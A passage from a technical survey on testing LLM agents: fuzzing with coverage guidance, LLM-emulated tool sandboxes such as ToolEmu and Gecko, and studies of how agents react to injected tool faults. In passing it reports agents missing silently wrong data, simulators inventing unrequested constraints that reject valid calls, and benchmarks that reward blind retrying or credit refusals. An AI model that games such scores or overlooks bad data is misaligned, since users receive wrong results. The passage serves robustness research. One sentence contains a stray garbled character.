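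The per-token figure may also overstate DIVERT's performance, because a mistake the agent makes before the branching point carries over into every branch and can count as a failure each time. The number of failing tasks does not have this problem. The simulated customer may have caused some of the failures in both methods. A language model judged more than 700 airline cases and found that 25% of the branched messages and 28% of the original ones missed the purpose of the task.

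The most useful extension for testing tool failures would be to branch on tool responses, which Nakash and colleagues leave to future work. A tester could then save the refund agent's state just before the response to issue_refund and continue from there twice, once with a confirmation and once with a timeout.

### Memories reached and memories misused

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares coverage guidance with a more detailed signal. It tests agents with persistent memory, a store of facts from earlier conversations that the agent searches when it gets a new request. The paper's fuzzer, U-Fuzz, looks for cases where the agent uses correct stored facts wrongly.

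U-Fuzz changes either the question or the memory. It can rephrase a question, ask about someone else, or ask for something that the memory does not contain. It can also update a fact, delete it, or change an unrelated one. For example, the memory may contain "Emma lives in Chicago", and U-Fuzz adds that she now lives in Seattle. If the agent's search ranks the Chicago record above the Seattle one, U-Fuzz counts a failure. This resembles the refund agent's stale record, except that here the memory also contains the correct information.

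Memory coverage is the share of stored memories that the tests have retrieved at least once. A fuzzer guided only by coverage keeps an input if it retrieves a memory that earlier inputs did not reach. U-Fuzz also keeps an input if it retrieves familiar memories in a new combination or order. This matters in Emma's case, because a search that returns Chicago before Seattle reaches the same two memories as one that returns Seattle before Chicago. When several kept inputs compete for the remaining runs, U-Fuzz gives priority to those with the highest score:

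score = (c + n) / 2, or (c + n + d) / 3 for a rephrased question

Here c is the share of retrieved memories that are new in the current round, n is 1 if the ranked list is new and 0 otherwise, and d measures how much the ranking differs from the original question's ranking. If a question about another person retrieves five memories, one of them new, and the ranked list is also new, the score is (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6. The score does not depend on whether the run failed, because U-Fuzz does not use failure results in its search.

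Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems with long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. Each method had 8,000 runs per system, and the results are averages over three repetitions. Each cell gives memory coverage, followed by the number of distinct failures.

| Memory system | Language model picks inputs, no feedback | Coverage-guided | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 47%, 22.0 | 59%, 27.7 | 62%, 45.3 |
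| A-Mem | 39%, 29.7 | 54%, 31.3 | 55%, 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 35%, 27.3 | 47%, 30.3 | 46%, 62.0 |
| MemOS | 45%, 26.0 | 65%, 30.0 | 67%, 53.7 |

Higher coverage did not always lead to more failures. Coverage guidance reached many more memories than a language model without feedback did. On Mem0, the number of failures rose in proportion, but on A-Mem it rose by only 5% while coverage rose by 38%. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, where each method had 4,000 runs, coverage on Mem0 rose from 42% to 60% while failures fell from 26.0 to 25.0. On Graphiti, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures as coverage guidance did, with slightly lower coverage.

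Coverage guidance was still better than random changes, which found only 12.7 to 21.7 failures on LoCoMo. It helps a fuzzer reach neglected memories but doesn't direct it to return to a memory and ask about it in another way. The difference between the two fuzzers may have other causes too, since U-Fuzz systematically tries the changes that apply to each input before it tries extra variants. Failures were rare for every method. The best result, 73.3 distinct failures on A-Mem, is fewer than one per 100 runs.

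The test may favour U-Fuzz, because its search favours changed rankings and some of the failures it counts are ranking errors that may never affect the agent's answer. Meng and colleagues partly address this with an experiment in which the fuzzer has access only to the agent's answers. U-Fuzz then keeps inputs that produce a new kind of answer, and a failure counts only if it shows in the answer. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,000 runs per setting, it still found more failures than random changes or a language model without feedback. The experiment doesn't include a coverage-guided fuzzer for comparison, because measuring memory coverage requires access to what the agent retrieves.

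### States of the tool environment

Tool calls and retrieved memories describe what the agent does. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* that testers should also cover the states of the software that agents act through, such as different database contents or permission settings. Serious failures may appear only after many valid steps have brought that software into a rare state.

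ASA-Fuzz uses language-model agents to build a fuzzer for a given program. The agents read the source code, select the variables that describe the program's state, insert code to log them, and write functions that produce valid inputs for the current state. The fuzzer keeps each input that leads to a new state.

Yin and colleagues tried this on a chess program from a security contest. The state was the position of the pieces, written as a string of 64 characters. They ran ASA-Fuzz and three other fuzzers for two hours each from the same seven starting inputs. AFL++, a standard fuzzer guided by code coverage, reached about 470 edges (jumps between blocks of code), and ASA-Fuzz reached about 450. But ASA-Fuzz found more than 100,000 board positions, 929 times as many as AFL++. The median number of moves that changed the board was about 25 for ASA-Fuzz and 3 for AFL++. Yin and colleagues think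 AFL++ mostly explored the code that rejects invalid moves.

How the fuzzers generate inputs also contributes to this gap. SGFuzz, another fuzzer in the comparison, also tracks program states but reached a median of only 2 moves because it rarely produced legal ones. A fuzzer therefore needs both a record of the state and a way to write inputs that can change it. The study covers only one program, tests no LLM agent, and measures success by board positions, which are what ASA-Fuzz searches for. The chess program contains a known memory bug, but the results give positions and moves, not failures found.

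The idea would still help with the refund agent's stale record. Run A leaves €40 in refunds for order 1042 in the payment ledger, while the run with the stale record leaves €80. A fuzzer that records the ledger total would detect a new state even though the tool calls are identical. The tester has to choose the recorded details carefully, because including the time of each payment would make every run look new, while recording only whether a refund exists would make these two runs look the same.

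### When a coverage figure is evidence

Coverage works best as a search guide when failures lie behind behaviour that ordinary inputs rarely reach, as in AgentDojo's hard tasks, and when the recorded detail changes on the way to a failure. Memory coverage becomes less useful once the tests have reached a memory, because the agent can still misuse it. A search guide can be wrong quite often without much harm, since the fuzzer only wastes some runs. It is riskier for testers to use the same coverage figure to decide that they have tested enough.

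A low coverage figure is good evidence of a gap in the tests. Xiong and colleagues studied ten agent systems and sampled 700 branch conditions that depend on model output. They counted a condition as fully covered if the developers' tests had exercised all its outcomes.

| Purpose of the condition | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool actions | 63 of 165 | 38% |
| Handling feedback from the agent's actions | 16 of 87 | 18% |
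| Recovering from errors | 9 of 51 | 18% |

Tool actions usually have a declared format, so test inputs for them are easy to write. Error recovery is harder to test because it often depends on what happened earlier in the run, which the test has to recreate. As a result, error-recovery code is among the least tested, even though it matters most after a tool failure.

High line coverage is much weaker evidence that a test suite is good. When Xiong and colleagues planted faults in the code that depends on model output, the ten systems ranked almost the same by line coverage as by faults caught. But suites with similar coverage can差 differ in how many faults they catch. The tests of OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, cover 57% of this code and catch 53% of the faults, while those of Aider, a coding agent, cover 54% and catch only 35%. The tests of Kimi Code, another coding agent, cover 93%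 of the lines and still miss 29% of the faults. Across the ten systems, the tests ran the altered code but still passed for roughly 26% of the faults.

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. It gives the model the rules that parts of the harness follow when they exchange data, such as the required fields of a tool call. In two hours per project, it raised line coverage of the code that depends on model output by 26 percentage points on average, 82% more than the strongest general-purpose test generator. Of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester detected 43 and the general-purpose generators 2, although every generator received the location of the faulty code. HarnessTester missed the other 83% because a test must not only run the faulty code but also supply an input that triggers the bug and check the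 result that the bug changes.

These figures are for harness code, which usually behaves the same way when a test repeats the same model output. A high figure is even weaker evidence about the model's own choices, because one good run marks a case as covered even if the agent fails on the next run.

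## How ToolEmu and later simulators stand in for real tools

Fuzzers lead agents to make tool calls that nobody planned. Real tools can charge fees, limit the number of calls and change real accounts. Mocks with fixed responses are safe, but testers can only prepare them for calls they expect. A tool simulator is also safe, and it responds to whatever call the agent makes, usually with the help of a language model. However, testers then have to work out whether a failure comes from the agent or the simulator.

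### ToolEmu's emulated tools

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) presented ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. ToolAlpaca had simulated tools a few months earlier to produce training data, but ToolEmu established the method for testing. Nobody has to program the tool, because ToolEmu needs only a specification of the tool's purpose, arguments, return values and possible errors. When the agent makes a call, a language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) reads the specification and the run so far, then writes the response. For the refund agent, the model would invent an order record with a kettle, a price and a delivery date. Its later responses should match these details because they remain in the text it reads.

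ToolEmu has two versions of this emulator. The standard version writes ordinary, plausible responses. The adversarial version also receives a description of what the user's instruction leaves open and what could go wrong as a result, and it sets up situations in which a careless agent is likely to cause harm. For example, if a customer asks for a refund for "the kettle", the adversarial emulator might return two kettle orders. This response fits the tool's specification, so the tool has not malfunctioned, but the agent fails if it refunds one of the orders without asking which kettle the customer means.

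After the run, another language model acts as the failure detector. It reads the trace and a description of the possible risks, and grades how safely the agent behaved. A separate evaluator grades helpfulness, because an agent could otherwise score well by refusing to do anything.

To check ToolEmu's emulator and evaluator, Ruan and colleagues had annotators judge whether the emulated responses could have come from a real tool and whether the agent had really failed. The annotators confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu had identified. The team also reproduced, on a real computer terminal, six of seven severe failures from an emulated one. The benchmark contained 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools, and the evaluator identified failures in 23.9% of cases even for the safest agent. These results are from 2023 models and provide little evidence about current agents.

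### Separate checks and a shared state

ToolEmu uses a single prompt to detect invalid arguments, keep track of earlier events and write the response. Later simulators use separate components for these tasks.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates the tools as well as their responses. A language model starts with a field such as financial trading, narrows it to a particular task and writes specifications for tools that would help with it. One specification is for an option price calculator with seven arguments and six error messages. When an agent calls a tool, the simulator first checks the arguments, partly with ordinary code and partly with a language model. If they are acceptable, the model writes a response based on the specification and a record of the current state. A simulated booking tool can therefore return "no seat available" once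 the record shows a full flight.

The state also helps define success. In one SynthTools task, a customer returns two items with defective screens. The agent must make eight tool calls, including checking whether the customer may return the items, restocking them and refunding $649.48. The warehouse record should rise from 0 to 2 items. SynthTools can compare the agent's calls and the final state with a known solution.

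Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator for a different purpose. An agent rehearses its tool calls in Gecko before it makes them with real tools. Gecko has five components:

1. **Argument validator:** Fixed rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments are complete and of the right type. A language model then looks for values that conflict with the tool's description, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects the stock symbol AAPL.
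2. **Response generator:** A language model writes a response that has the declared format and agrees with the current state.
3. **State estimator:** A language model updates a written summary of the state, for example from three apples in a shopping cart to two.
4. **Feedback generator:** A language model turns the user's request into a checklist and judges whether the run has completed it.
5. **Schema converter:** A language model rewrites the specifications of new tools in a common format.

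Rehearsing in Gecko raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of multi-step tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%. The rate was 68.0% without the state estimator and 70.5% without the argument validator.

*ToolSimulator*, from AWS's agent toolkit Strands Agents, has a similar design. The developer marks a tool's function for simulation, and ToolSimulator intercepts each call before it reaches the function, so the function's body can be empty. The developer can describe the starting state in ordinary language, such as three flights a day and no bookings. Tools that depend on the same database can share a state, so a change made through one is visible through the others. Strands Agents recommends comparing the state before and after a run, and still testing the most important operations against live services. It gives no figures for how closely the simulated responses match real ones.

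ToolSimulator can also force responses into an exact format. This protects the developer's code from malformed data, but the simulator can still return a flight that contradicts the stored state, causing a silent failure that the tester did not plan.

### One simulated refund

The refund agent's third call shows how the parts fit together. The details are made up, but the steps follow the designs above.

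| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Specification | issue_refund takes an order number and a positive amount in euros. It returns a refund number, or an error if the order is unknown or the amount invalid. |
| State before the call | Order 1042: kettle, €40, delivered 3 March, refunds: none |
| Arguments | order 1042, €40 |
| Check | Both arguments are present and have the right type, the amount is positive and the order exists. |
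| Response | confirmed, refund no. 77 |
| State after the call | Order 1042: kettle, €40, delivered 3 March, refunds: €40 (no. 77) |

A tester can use a state like this to simulate the lost response from the first faulted run. The simulator records the refund but returns only "request timed out". If the agent looks up the order again, it finds refund no. 77, which a fixed mock would not show.

Suppose the agent calls issue_refund again without looking. The specification doesn't mention second refunds. In this example the shop's real payment service allows them, but a language model simulating it may return an error, as if no shop ever refunded more than the customer paid. The agent has then made the mistake the tester is looking for, but the state still shows €40 in refunds, so a failure detector that checks only the final state would pass the run.

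### How often the responses are right

The tools in SynthTools don't exist outside the simulator, so nobody can compare their responses with real ones. Castellani and colleagues instead used a language model to judge whether each response followed the tool's specification. They made 8 to 10 test calls per tool, many of them deliberately invalid.

| Type of test call | Responses judged correct |
|---|---|
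| An argument is missing or has the wrong type | 95.9% |
| The format is right, but the call breaks a documented rule | 83.6% |
| The call is fully valid | 82.5% |
| All calls | 86.2% |

Ordinary code does most of the processing for the first type of call, which helps explain the high score. Castellani and colleagues trace most mistakes on valid calls to incomplete specifications, which leave the model to make up the missing details.

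The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 94%, together with a count of mistakes per tool. The simulator made no mistakes on 57% of the tools, one on 32%, two on 7% and three on 3%. The average is therefore

0.32 × 1 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.55 mistakes per tool,

or about 6% of 8 to 10 responses, which fits the 94%. An accuracy of 86.2% would mean between 1.1 and 1.4 mistakes per tool, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of responses. Castellani and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 94% and its breakdown already appeared in the first version of the paper, so they are probably left over from an earlier audit. The 86.2% is the safer figure, since it matches the paper's current description of the tests and comes with results for each type of call.

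The difference matters in long runs. If mistakes were independent, an eight-call task would run without a simulator mistake 61% of the time at 94% accuracy, but only 30% of the time at 86.2%. The true share is probably higher than 30%, because the mistakes cluster in a few tools and the audit removes tools with more than one mistake. Even so, the simulator rather than the agent may be at fault in some failed runs.

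Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, compared simulators with a real service, the workplace application Lark. They took 50 recorded calls to 14 Lark tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each simulated call, they rebuilt the state from before the real one, so a simulator could not fail merely because a user or calendar was missing.

One simulator was a language model that had only the tools' documentation. The other was Python code that a language model wrote to reproduce the observed behaviour of the real servers, including changes to their state. To observe that behaviour, the team ran valid and invalid calls on the servers with test accounts and recorded the responses. People wrote the valid calls, and a language model altered them to produce the invalid ones, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments.

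| Simulator | Real successes reproduced as successes | Real failures reproduced as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Built from observed calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines two shares. Of the 20 calls that succeeded in the documentation-only simulator, 12 had succeeded on the real server, so its precision is 60%. It reproduced 12 of the 25 real successes, so its recall is 48%. The score is

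F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.48 / (0.60 + 0.48) = 53.3%.

The simulator built from observed calls scored 93.8%. The documentation-only simulator agreed with the real server on 29 of 50 calls (58%).

The gap is large enough to be convincing even though the test covers only one application. The 93.8% is less certain because Wang and colleagues do not mention, in describing the test, keeping the 50 calls separate from those used to build the simulator, and a simulator should do well on calls it was built from.

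### Why error responses are hard to simulate

The results in the table don't suggest that failures are harder to reproduce than successes. The documentation-only simulator did better on failures, and SynthTools was most accurate on badly formed calls. But these tests mostly check whether an error occurs at all, so a simulator that returns errors too readily will get many of the failures right. It is much harder to return the same error as the real tool, and only when the real tool would.

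Tool specifications are a poor guide to simulating errors. A successful response has a declared format, and many values are usually plausible within it. If look_up_order returns a delivery date of 4 March instead of 3 March, the test works just as well. An error depends on a particular condition, and Wang and colleagues note that documentation often omits these conditions and how the server handles them. Their documentation-only simulator used generic error templates, whereas Lark's server returns specific codes and formats. That simulator's responses scored 0.32 against the real ones on METEOR, a measure of text similarity from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for the simulator built from observed calls. An agent may need the error code to decide whether to correct an argument, wait or ask for permission, so a generic message can change what it does next.

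Real servers also signal errors in different ways. Wang and colleagues found status flags unreliable, because a server may report success and put an error code in the body of the response. SynthTools treats a similar response as a simulator mistake. In its example, a tool looks up a nonexistent regulation and returns the success code 200 with the text "Invalid regulation ID". A real service might respond the same way, and only calls to that service could show whether it does.

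Some tool errors don't depend on the call's arguments. A slow network may cause a timeout, and other users' calls may trigger a rate limit. A specification may list these errors, but the simulator cannot determine from it when they will occur, so the tester has to inject them.

When a specification leaves a case open, the simulator's designers have to choose whether it should err toward rejecting valid calls or accepting invalid ones. In SynthTools, 58.3% of the simulator's mistakes were invented errors on valid calls. Another 31.5% had the right status but the wrong content, and only 10.0% were calls that the simulator accepted but should have rejected. The documentation-only simulator for Lark also rejected many valid calls because the model made up constraints.

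Gecko, by contrast, instructs its validator's language model to accept an argument when in doubt. In a test with three models, the validator accepted all valid arguments and caught all format errors, but it detected only 63–71% of the values that conflicted with a tool's description. The response generator is even more permissive. If the agent asks for data that the state doesn't contain, the generator must invent a realistic record instead of returning "not found". This helps an agent rehearse without access to the real database. But if a customer mistyped an order number, the refund agent would receive a plausible order, so a tester could not find out how the agent handles an unknown order number.

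*Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that avoids invented data by replaying recorded responses from real services. If a new call means the same as a recorded one, for example when they differ only in whether a search term is plural, the simulator returns the recorded response unchanged. Otherwise it returns an explicit error. In an evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. The drawback is that even a sensible call produces an error if no equivalent call was recorded.

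### Simulator mistakes that look like agent failures

Suppose the simulator rejects the refund for order 1042 because the amount lacks a currency code, although the real service has no such rule. The agent adds the code and receives another invented error, then tells the customer that it can't issue the refund. The trace shows changed arguments, repeated calls and an unfinished task. An agent that handles errors badly could leave the same trace, so the tester has to know what the real service accepts to tell whether the simulator or the agent caused the failure.

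Zhang and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in Gecko. They had GPT-4o solve multi-step tasks and used the benchmark's official evaluator to establish which solutions were correct. Gecko's feedback generator then judged the same solutions, once from runs with real tools and once from runs with simulated ones. It wrongly marked 3.3% of the correct solutions as failures with real tools and 8.7% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the incorrect solutions in both settings, so in this test the simulator's mistakes only made good agents look worse.

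A simulator that accepts invalid calls can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues describe agents that must schedule a meeting in Lark but have only a colleague's phone number. The agent should first use it to look up the colleague's internal ID, but weaker models sometimes enter the phone number as the ID. The real tool rejects that call. A lenient simulator might accept it and report that the meeting is scheduled, so the agent would appear to have succeeded.

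Wang and colleagues consider accepting invalid calls the most harmful mistake a simulator can make. Castellani and colleagues agree, because SynthTools can generate a new response when its judge spots an invented error, whereas a wrongly accepted call may end up in the training data. This ranking makes sense for training data, but invented errors are more serious in a robustness test because each one adds an explicit failure that the tester did not inject. If they occur in runs meant to have working tools, the agent's normal success rate falls and the injected fault appears less damaging than it is.

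Testers can look for these mistakes before they test any agent. *EnvSimBench (2026)* is a benchmark for simulators that checks each simulated step against an answer computed by a program. For a particular tool, testers can repeat a sample of calls on the real service, as Wang and colleagues did, or have people review the reported failures, as Ruan and colleagues did for ToolEmu. They can also simulate fewer tools. In tests with airline and retail tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran the tools that only read data against the benchmark's own databases and simulated only those that change data, because Gecko had no access to the existing bookings and orders. For the refund agent, the tester would use a real look_up_order and a simulated issue_refund. The tester would then have to add the simulated refund to the order record, or a second lookup would still show no refund.

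## How agents respond to explicit errors and to plausible wrong data

Once testers trust a tool's simulated responses, they can replace one with a faulty response and watch what the agent does next. Agents notice explicit failures far more often than silent ones, but which kind does more damage depends on the test.

### Eight kinds of abnormal response

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that the faults tested in *AgentRobustBench* also occur in practice. They linked each fault to a published study or to an issue on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The next table lists eight kinds of abnormal response, with an example of each for the refund agent and the closest GitHub issue they collected.

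| Response | Example for the refund agent | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | look_up_order returns "request timed out" | LangChain sets no time limit by default, so an agent can hang forever |
| Rate limit | check_policy returns "too many requests" | OpenAI's Python library runs into undocumented differences in rate limits |
| Denied permission | issue_refund returns "unauthorised" because its credentials have expired | A LangChain request lacks its authorisation header and fails silently |
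| Changed schema | issue_refund rejects the argument "amount", which now has to be "refund_amount" | A tool definition changes, and Ollama, a program that runs models locally, crashes |
| Truncated data | The customer has three orders, but look_up_order returns two | None |
| Stale data | The record from 13 March omits the refund of 14 March | None |
| Plausible wrong value | look_up_order gives the kettle's price as €52 instead of €40 | A tool described as a search for direct flights finds flights with one stop |
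| Reported success without effect | issue_refund returns "confirmed, refund no. 77", but no money moves | None |

The first four failures are explicit, and the last four are silent if nothing in the response marks the data as incomplete or old. The last column has gaps because all six faults that AgentRobustBench injects during a run are explicit errors, so Zhou and colleagues didn't need examples of truncated or stale data. The gaps are not evidence that silent failures are rare. Zhou and colleagues cite the flight search as a reason to test misleading tool descriptions and similar tools that an agent might confuse, not wrong data.

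The issues are also weaker evidence for the explicit errors than they appear. Several involve programs such as Ollama, which run models rather than tools, so they concern the connection between the harness and the language model. A single issue shows that a problem occurred, but not how common it is.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* counts the types of failure reported in 1,774 projects that offer tools through MCP. GPT-4o classified 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from these projects and identified a type of failure in 14,568. Of these, 71% were explicit errors, 15% were wrong content in a valid format, 8% were calls that never received a response, 4% were responses in an invalid format and 2% were delays. The researchers caution that GitHub issues over-represent failures that persist and are easy to reproduce. Silent failures are probably under-represented,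 since somebody has to notice a wrong value before reporting it.

### Detection with and without an error message

Kraishan tested whether agents notice the two kinds of failure equally well. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark whose simulated tools include a file system, a travel-booking service and a car's controls. An injector between agent and tools made one call fail in each run. It used four faults:

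- **Timeout:** the tool returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the response states that the tool is unavailable.
- **Changed schema:** the tool rejects an argument as unknown, as if someone had renamed the parameter.
- **Wrong value:** the call takes effect as usual, but the injector changes the response. It moves a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

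Six models completed 1,920 runs, some without a fault. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool. Kraishan measured detection by having a language model read one tool call, the tool's response and the agent's next message, then judge whether the agent had treated the response as a problem. The judging model was not told whether there was a fault. Kraishan also judged 92 runs by hand and agreed with the model in 86% of cases.

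| Condition | Agent treated the response as a problem | Same end state as a run without a fault | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Changed schema | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

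Agents sometimes reported a problem when the call had succeeded, so the first row is the right baseline. Explicit errors raised the rate of reported problems by about 65 percentage points, and wrong values raised it by 32. Agents noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often, even though the errors call for different reactions. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a response.

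An agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the task, but it can recognise a wrong value only by comparing the response with something else. In some runs it could do so, for example when a car's fuel level exceeded the size of its tank or a list had become shorter since the last call. Other wrong values may give no such clue. A price of €52 for a kettle is believable unless a different price appears elsewhere in the run. Agents missed the wrong value in 41% of runs, but this figure includes runs where they had nothing to compare the value with, so it overstates how often they were careless.

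Kraishan cites an earlier study by Sun and colleagues (2024), in which models often accepted the results of a deliberately faulty calculator. *ChaosLLM* (2025), another early work, described slightly wrong outputs as a weak point of agents.

Wrong values hardly affected the end state, but the agent may still have passed them on to users, because the comparison covers only the data held by the tools. If a customer just asks what the kettle cost, the refund agent can give the wrong price, €52, and still leave the database correct. The error would show up in the end state if the agent refunded €52.

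Overall, agents recovered about equally often whether or not they noticed the fault, reaching the expected end state in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed it and 55.7% of those in which they did not. This comparison mixes faults that are easy to notice with faults that do little harm. Within each type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, but the link became weaker and uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

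Kraishan then tried the obvious remedy with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, adding a prompt instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was what the agent expected. Detection of wrong values did not meaningfully change, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Reasoning variants

The six models form three pairs, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning variant from the same family that works through a problem in writing before it acts. Kraishan compared the models on the same tasks and faults. Each cell below gives the reasoning variant's figure first, then the ordinary model's.

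| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Reached the expected end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek (R1 / V3) | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

An agent "changed the next action" if its first call after the fault used a different tool or different arguments. Across all 450 pairs of runs, the reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery differed by only 2.4 points, well within the margin of error. Kraishan suggests that the extra deliberation may help a model more with finding another action than with checking a value.

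The pattern depends heavily on Qwen3, the only family with a clear difference in both respects. For Claude, the difference in noticing disappears in one of the two statistical analyses. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute.

Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation, because the judge counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. A reasoning variant might recognise a fault while deliberating and change its plan without mentioning the fault in its message, so it would appear to act more and notice less. A better test would also measure detection from behaviour, for example by checking whether the agent looks up a suspicious value again. The recovery figures don't depend on the judge, though, and they give no reason to expect a reasoning variant to be safer when tools fail.

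### ToolMaze's grid of tasks and faults

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built the benchmark ToolMaze to control how many other ways an agent can finish each task, which Kraishan's tasks were not designed to do. ToolMaze has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools that return fixed responses. The team first laid out each task as a graph showing which tool calls depend on the results of others, and listed every valid route through it. A language model then turned the graph into a user's request.

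The tasks have four levels of structure, with 100 tasks in each:

- **Level 1:** a single chain of calls in which no tool has a substitute.
- **Level 2:** one step that the agent can perform in another way, with a different tool or with several tools.
- **Level 3:** a series of calls that the agent can replace with a different series.
- **Level 4:** several such choices in the same task.

The grid's other dimension is the type of fault, which is either explicit or silent and either affects only the first call or persists. In tasks with alternative tools, the fault attaches to whichever tool the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The next table gives the correct reaction to each fault and how often agents reacted that way, averaged over nine models that were warned in their prompts that tools might fail. The two rates for silent faults are calculated from the gaps that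 Zhu and colleagues report.

| | Fault affects the first call only | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "Service Temporarily Unavailable": try again (81%) | "Tool Permanently Removed": use another tool, or stop and report (38%) |
| **Silent** | A negative stock count, once: notice it and try again (28%) | A corrupted response on every call: notice it, then use another tool, or stop and report (18%) |

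An explicit error in ToolMaze usually shows whether the fault is temporary or permanent, because the agent can read whether the tool is overloaded or gone. With a silent fault, the agent has to call the tool again to find out. Many of the silent faults are also more blatant than Kraishan's. They include impossible physical values, contradictions within a response and text unrelated to the call. An attentive reader could have spotted many of these faults, so the low recovery rates are better evidence that agents fail to check content.

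Agents did best at level 2, where one substitution was enough. Level 1 was harder because the fault persists and the agent can only stop and explain why. At levels 3 and 4, where the chains are longer and offer more choices, agents recovered less often and made more unnecessary calls.

The differences between models are large. The next table compares the share of tasks that four of the nine models each completed with the ordinary prompt and with the prompt that warns of faults.

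| Model | Working tools | Explicit, first call | Explicit, persistent | Silent, first call | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 76% | 27% → 40% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60% → 65% | 30% → 43% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 37% → 44% | 23% → 25% | 10% → 9% | 7% → 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42% → 49% | 19% → 24% | 3% → 10% | 2% → 6% |

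With the ordinary prompt, none of these models completed more than a tenth of the tasks with a silent fault. The warning helped Claude and Gemini a great deal, but Kraishan's extra line had no effect. The wording may partly explain the difference, since ToolMaze's prompt includes instructions for spotting missing fields and unreasonable values, and for stopping if no tool can do the job. The models and the faults also differ, so the two experiments don't show which factor matters most.

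Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with faults, so it is unclear whether the warning would also make agents reject good responses. This matters for a shop whose tools work nearly all the time. These models are also all older than the current frontier models.

### When blind retrying earns a good score

Many fault-injection tests make each call fail at random. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, argue that such tests confuse good decisions with luck. If a random fault has cleared by the next call, an agent that always retries looks robust. If the fault happens to persist, a sensible retry looks like a mistake. The team, from Amazon, therefore fixes in advance which of three conditions applies to a run:

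- **Retrying works:** no tool is permanently blocked, although calls can still fail at random.
- **Another tool is needed:** one tool is blocked for the whole run, but a different tool or route can do the same job.
- **No path remains:** every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the task on.

A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose every unblocked call fails with a probability of 0.4, and the failures are independent explicit errors. One refund agent ignores the error messages and makes the same call up to three times. It succeeds with a probability of

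1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

A second agent stops after the first error and correctly tells staff that the refund has not gone through. It completes only 60% of its refunds. A third agent tries up to three times, then looks for another tool, and reports the problem if there is none. If every fault is random and there is no substitute tool, the third agent also scores 93.6%, so the test cannot distinguish it from the agent that ignores error messages.

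Now suppose that each of the three conditions applies to a third of the runs, and that a justified report counts as success when no path remains. The agent that only repeats itself succeeds in the first condition and fails in the other two:

(93.6% + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 31%.

The third agent can also make up to three attempts with the substitute tool, and it reports correctly when every route is blocked:

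(93.6% + 93.6% + 100%) / 3 ≈ 96%.

AgentRobustBench replaces the response to the model's first tool call with an error and scores what the model does next. A retry with the correct tool earns full marks, and giving up earns none. This applies even when the error is for invalid or expired credentials, though repeating the call with the same credentials would be pointless with a real tool. Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures of a small model trained to use tools. In 47% of them, the model made no second call and often suggested that the user try again later. For expired credentials, such a reply may be more sensible than a retry.

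Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the model on tasks with misleading inputs and tool descriptions. Its failures after injected errors fell from 808 to 702, which they attribute to more persistent retrying. They are probably right, but the score doesn't show whether the model learned when to retry.

In Kraishan's study, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. That explanation may not fit the test, because the description of the method states that each fault occurs once and that later calls work normally. If the tool did come back, an agent that ignored the error message and tried again would have done better than one that believed it and looked for a way around the missing tool.

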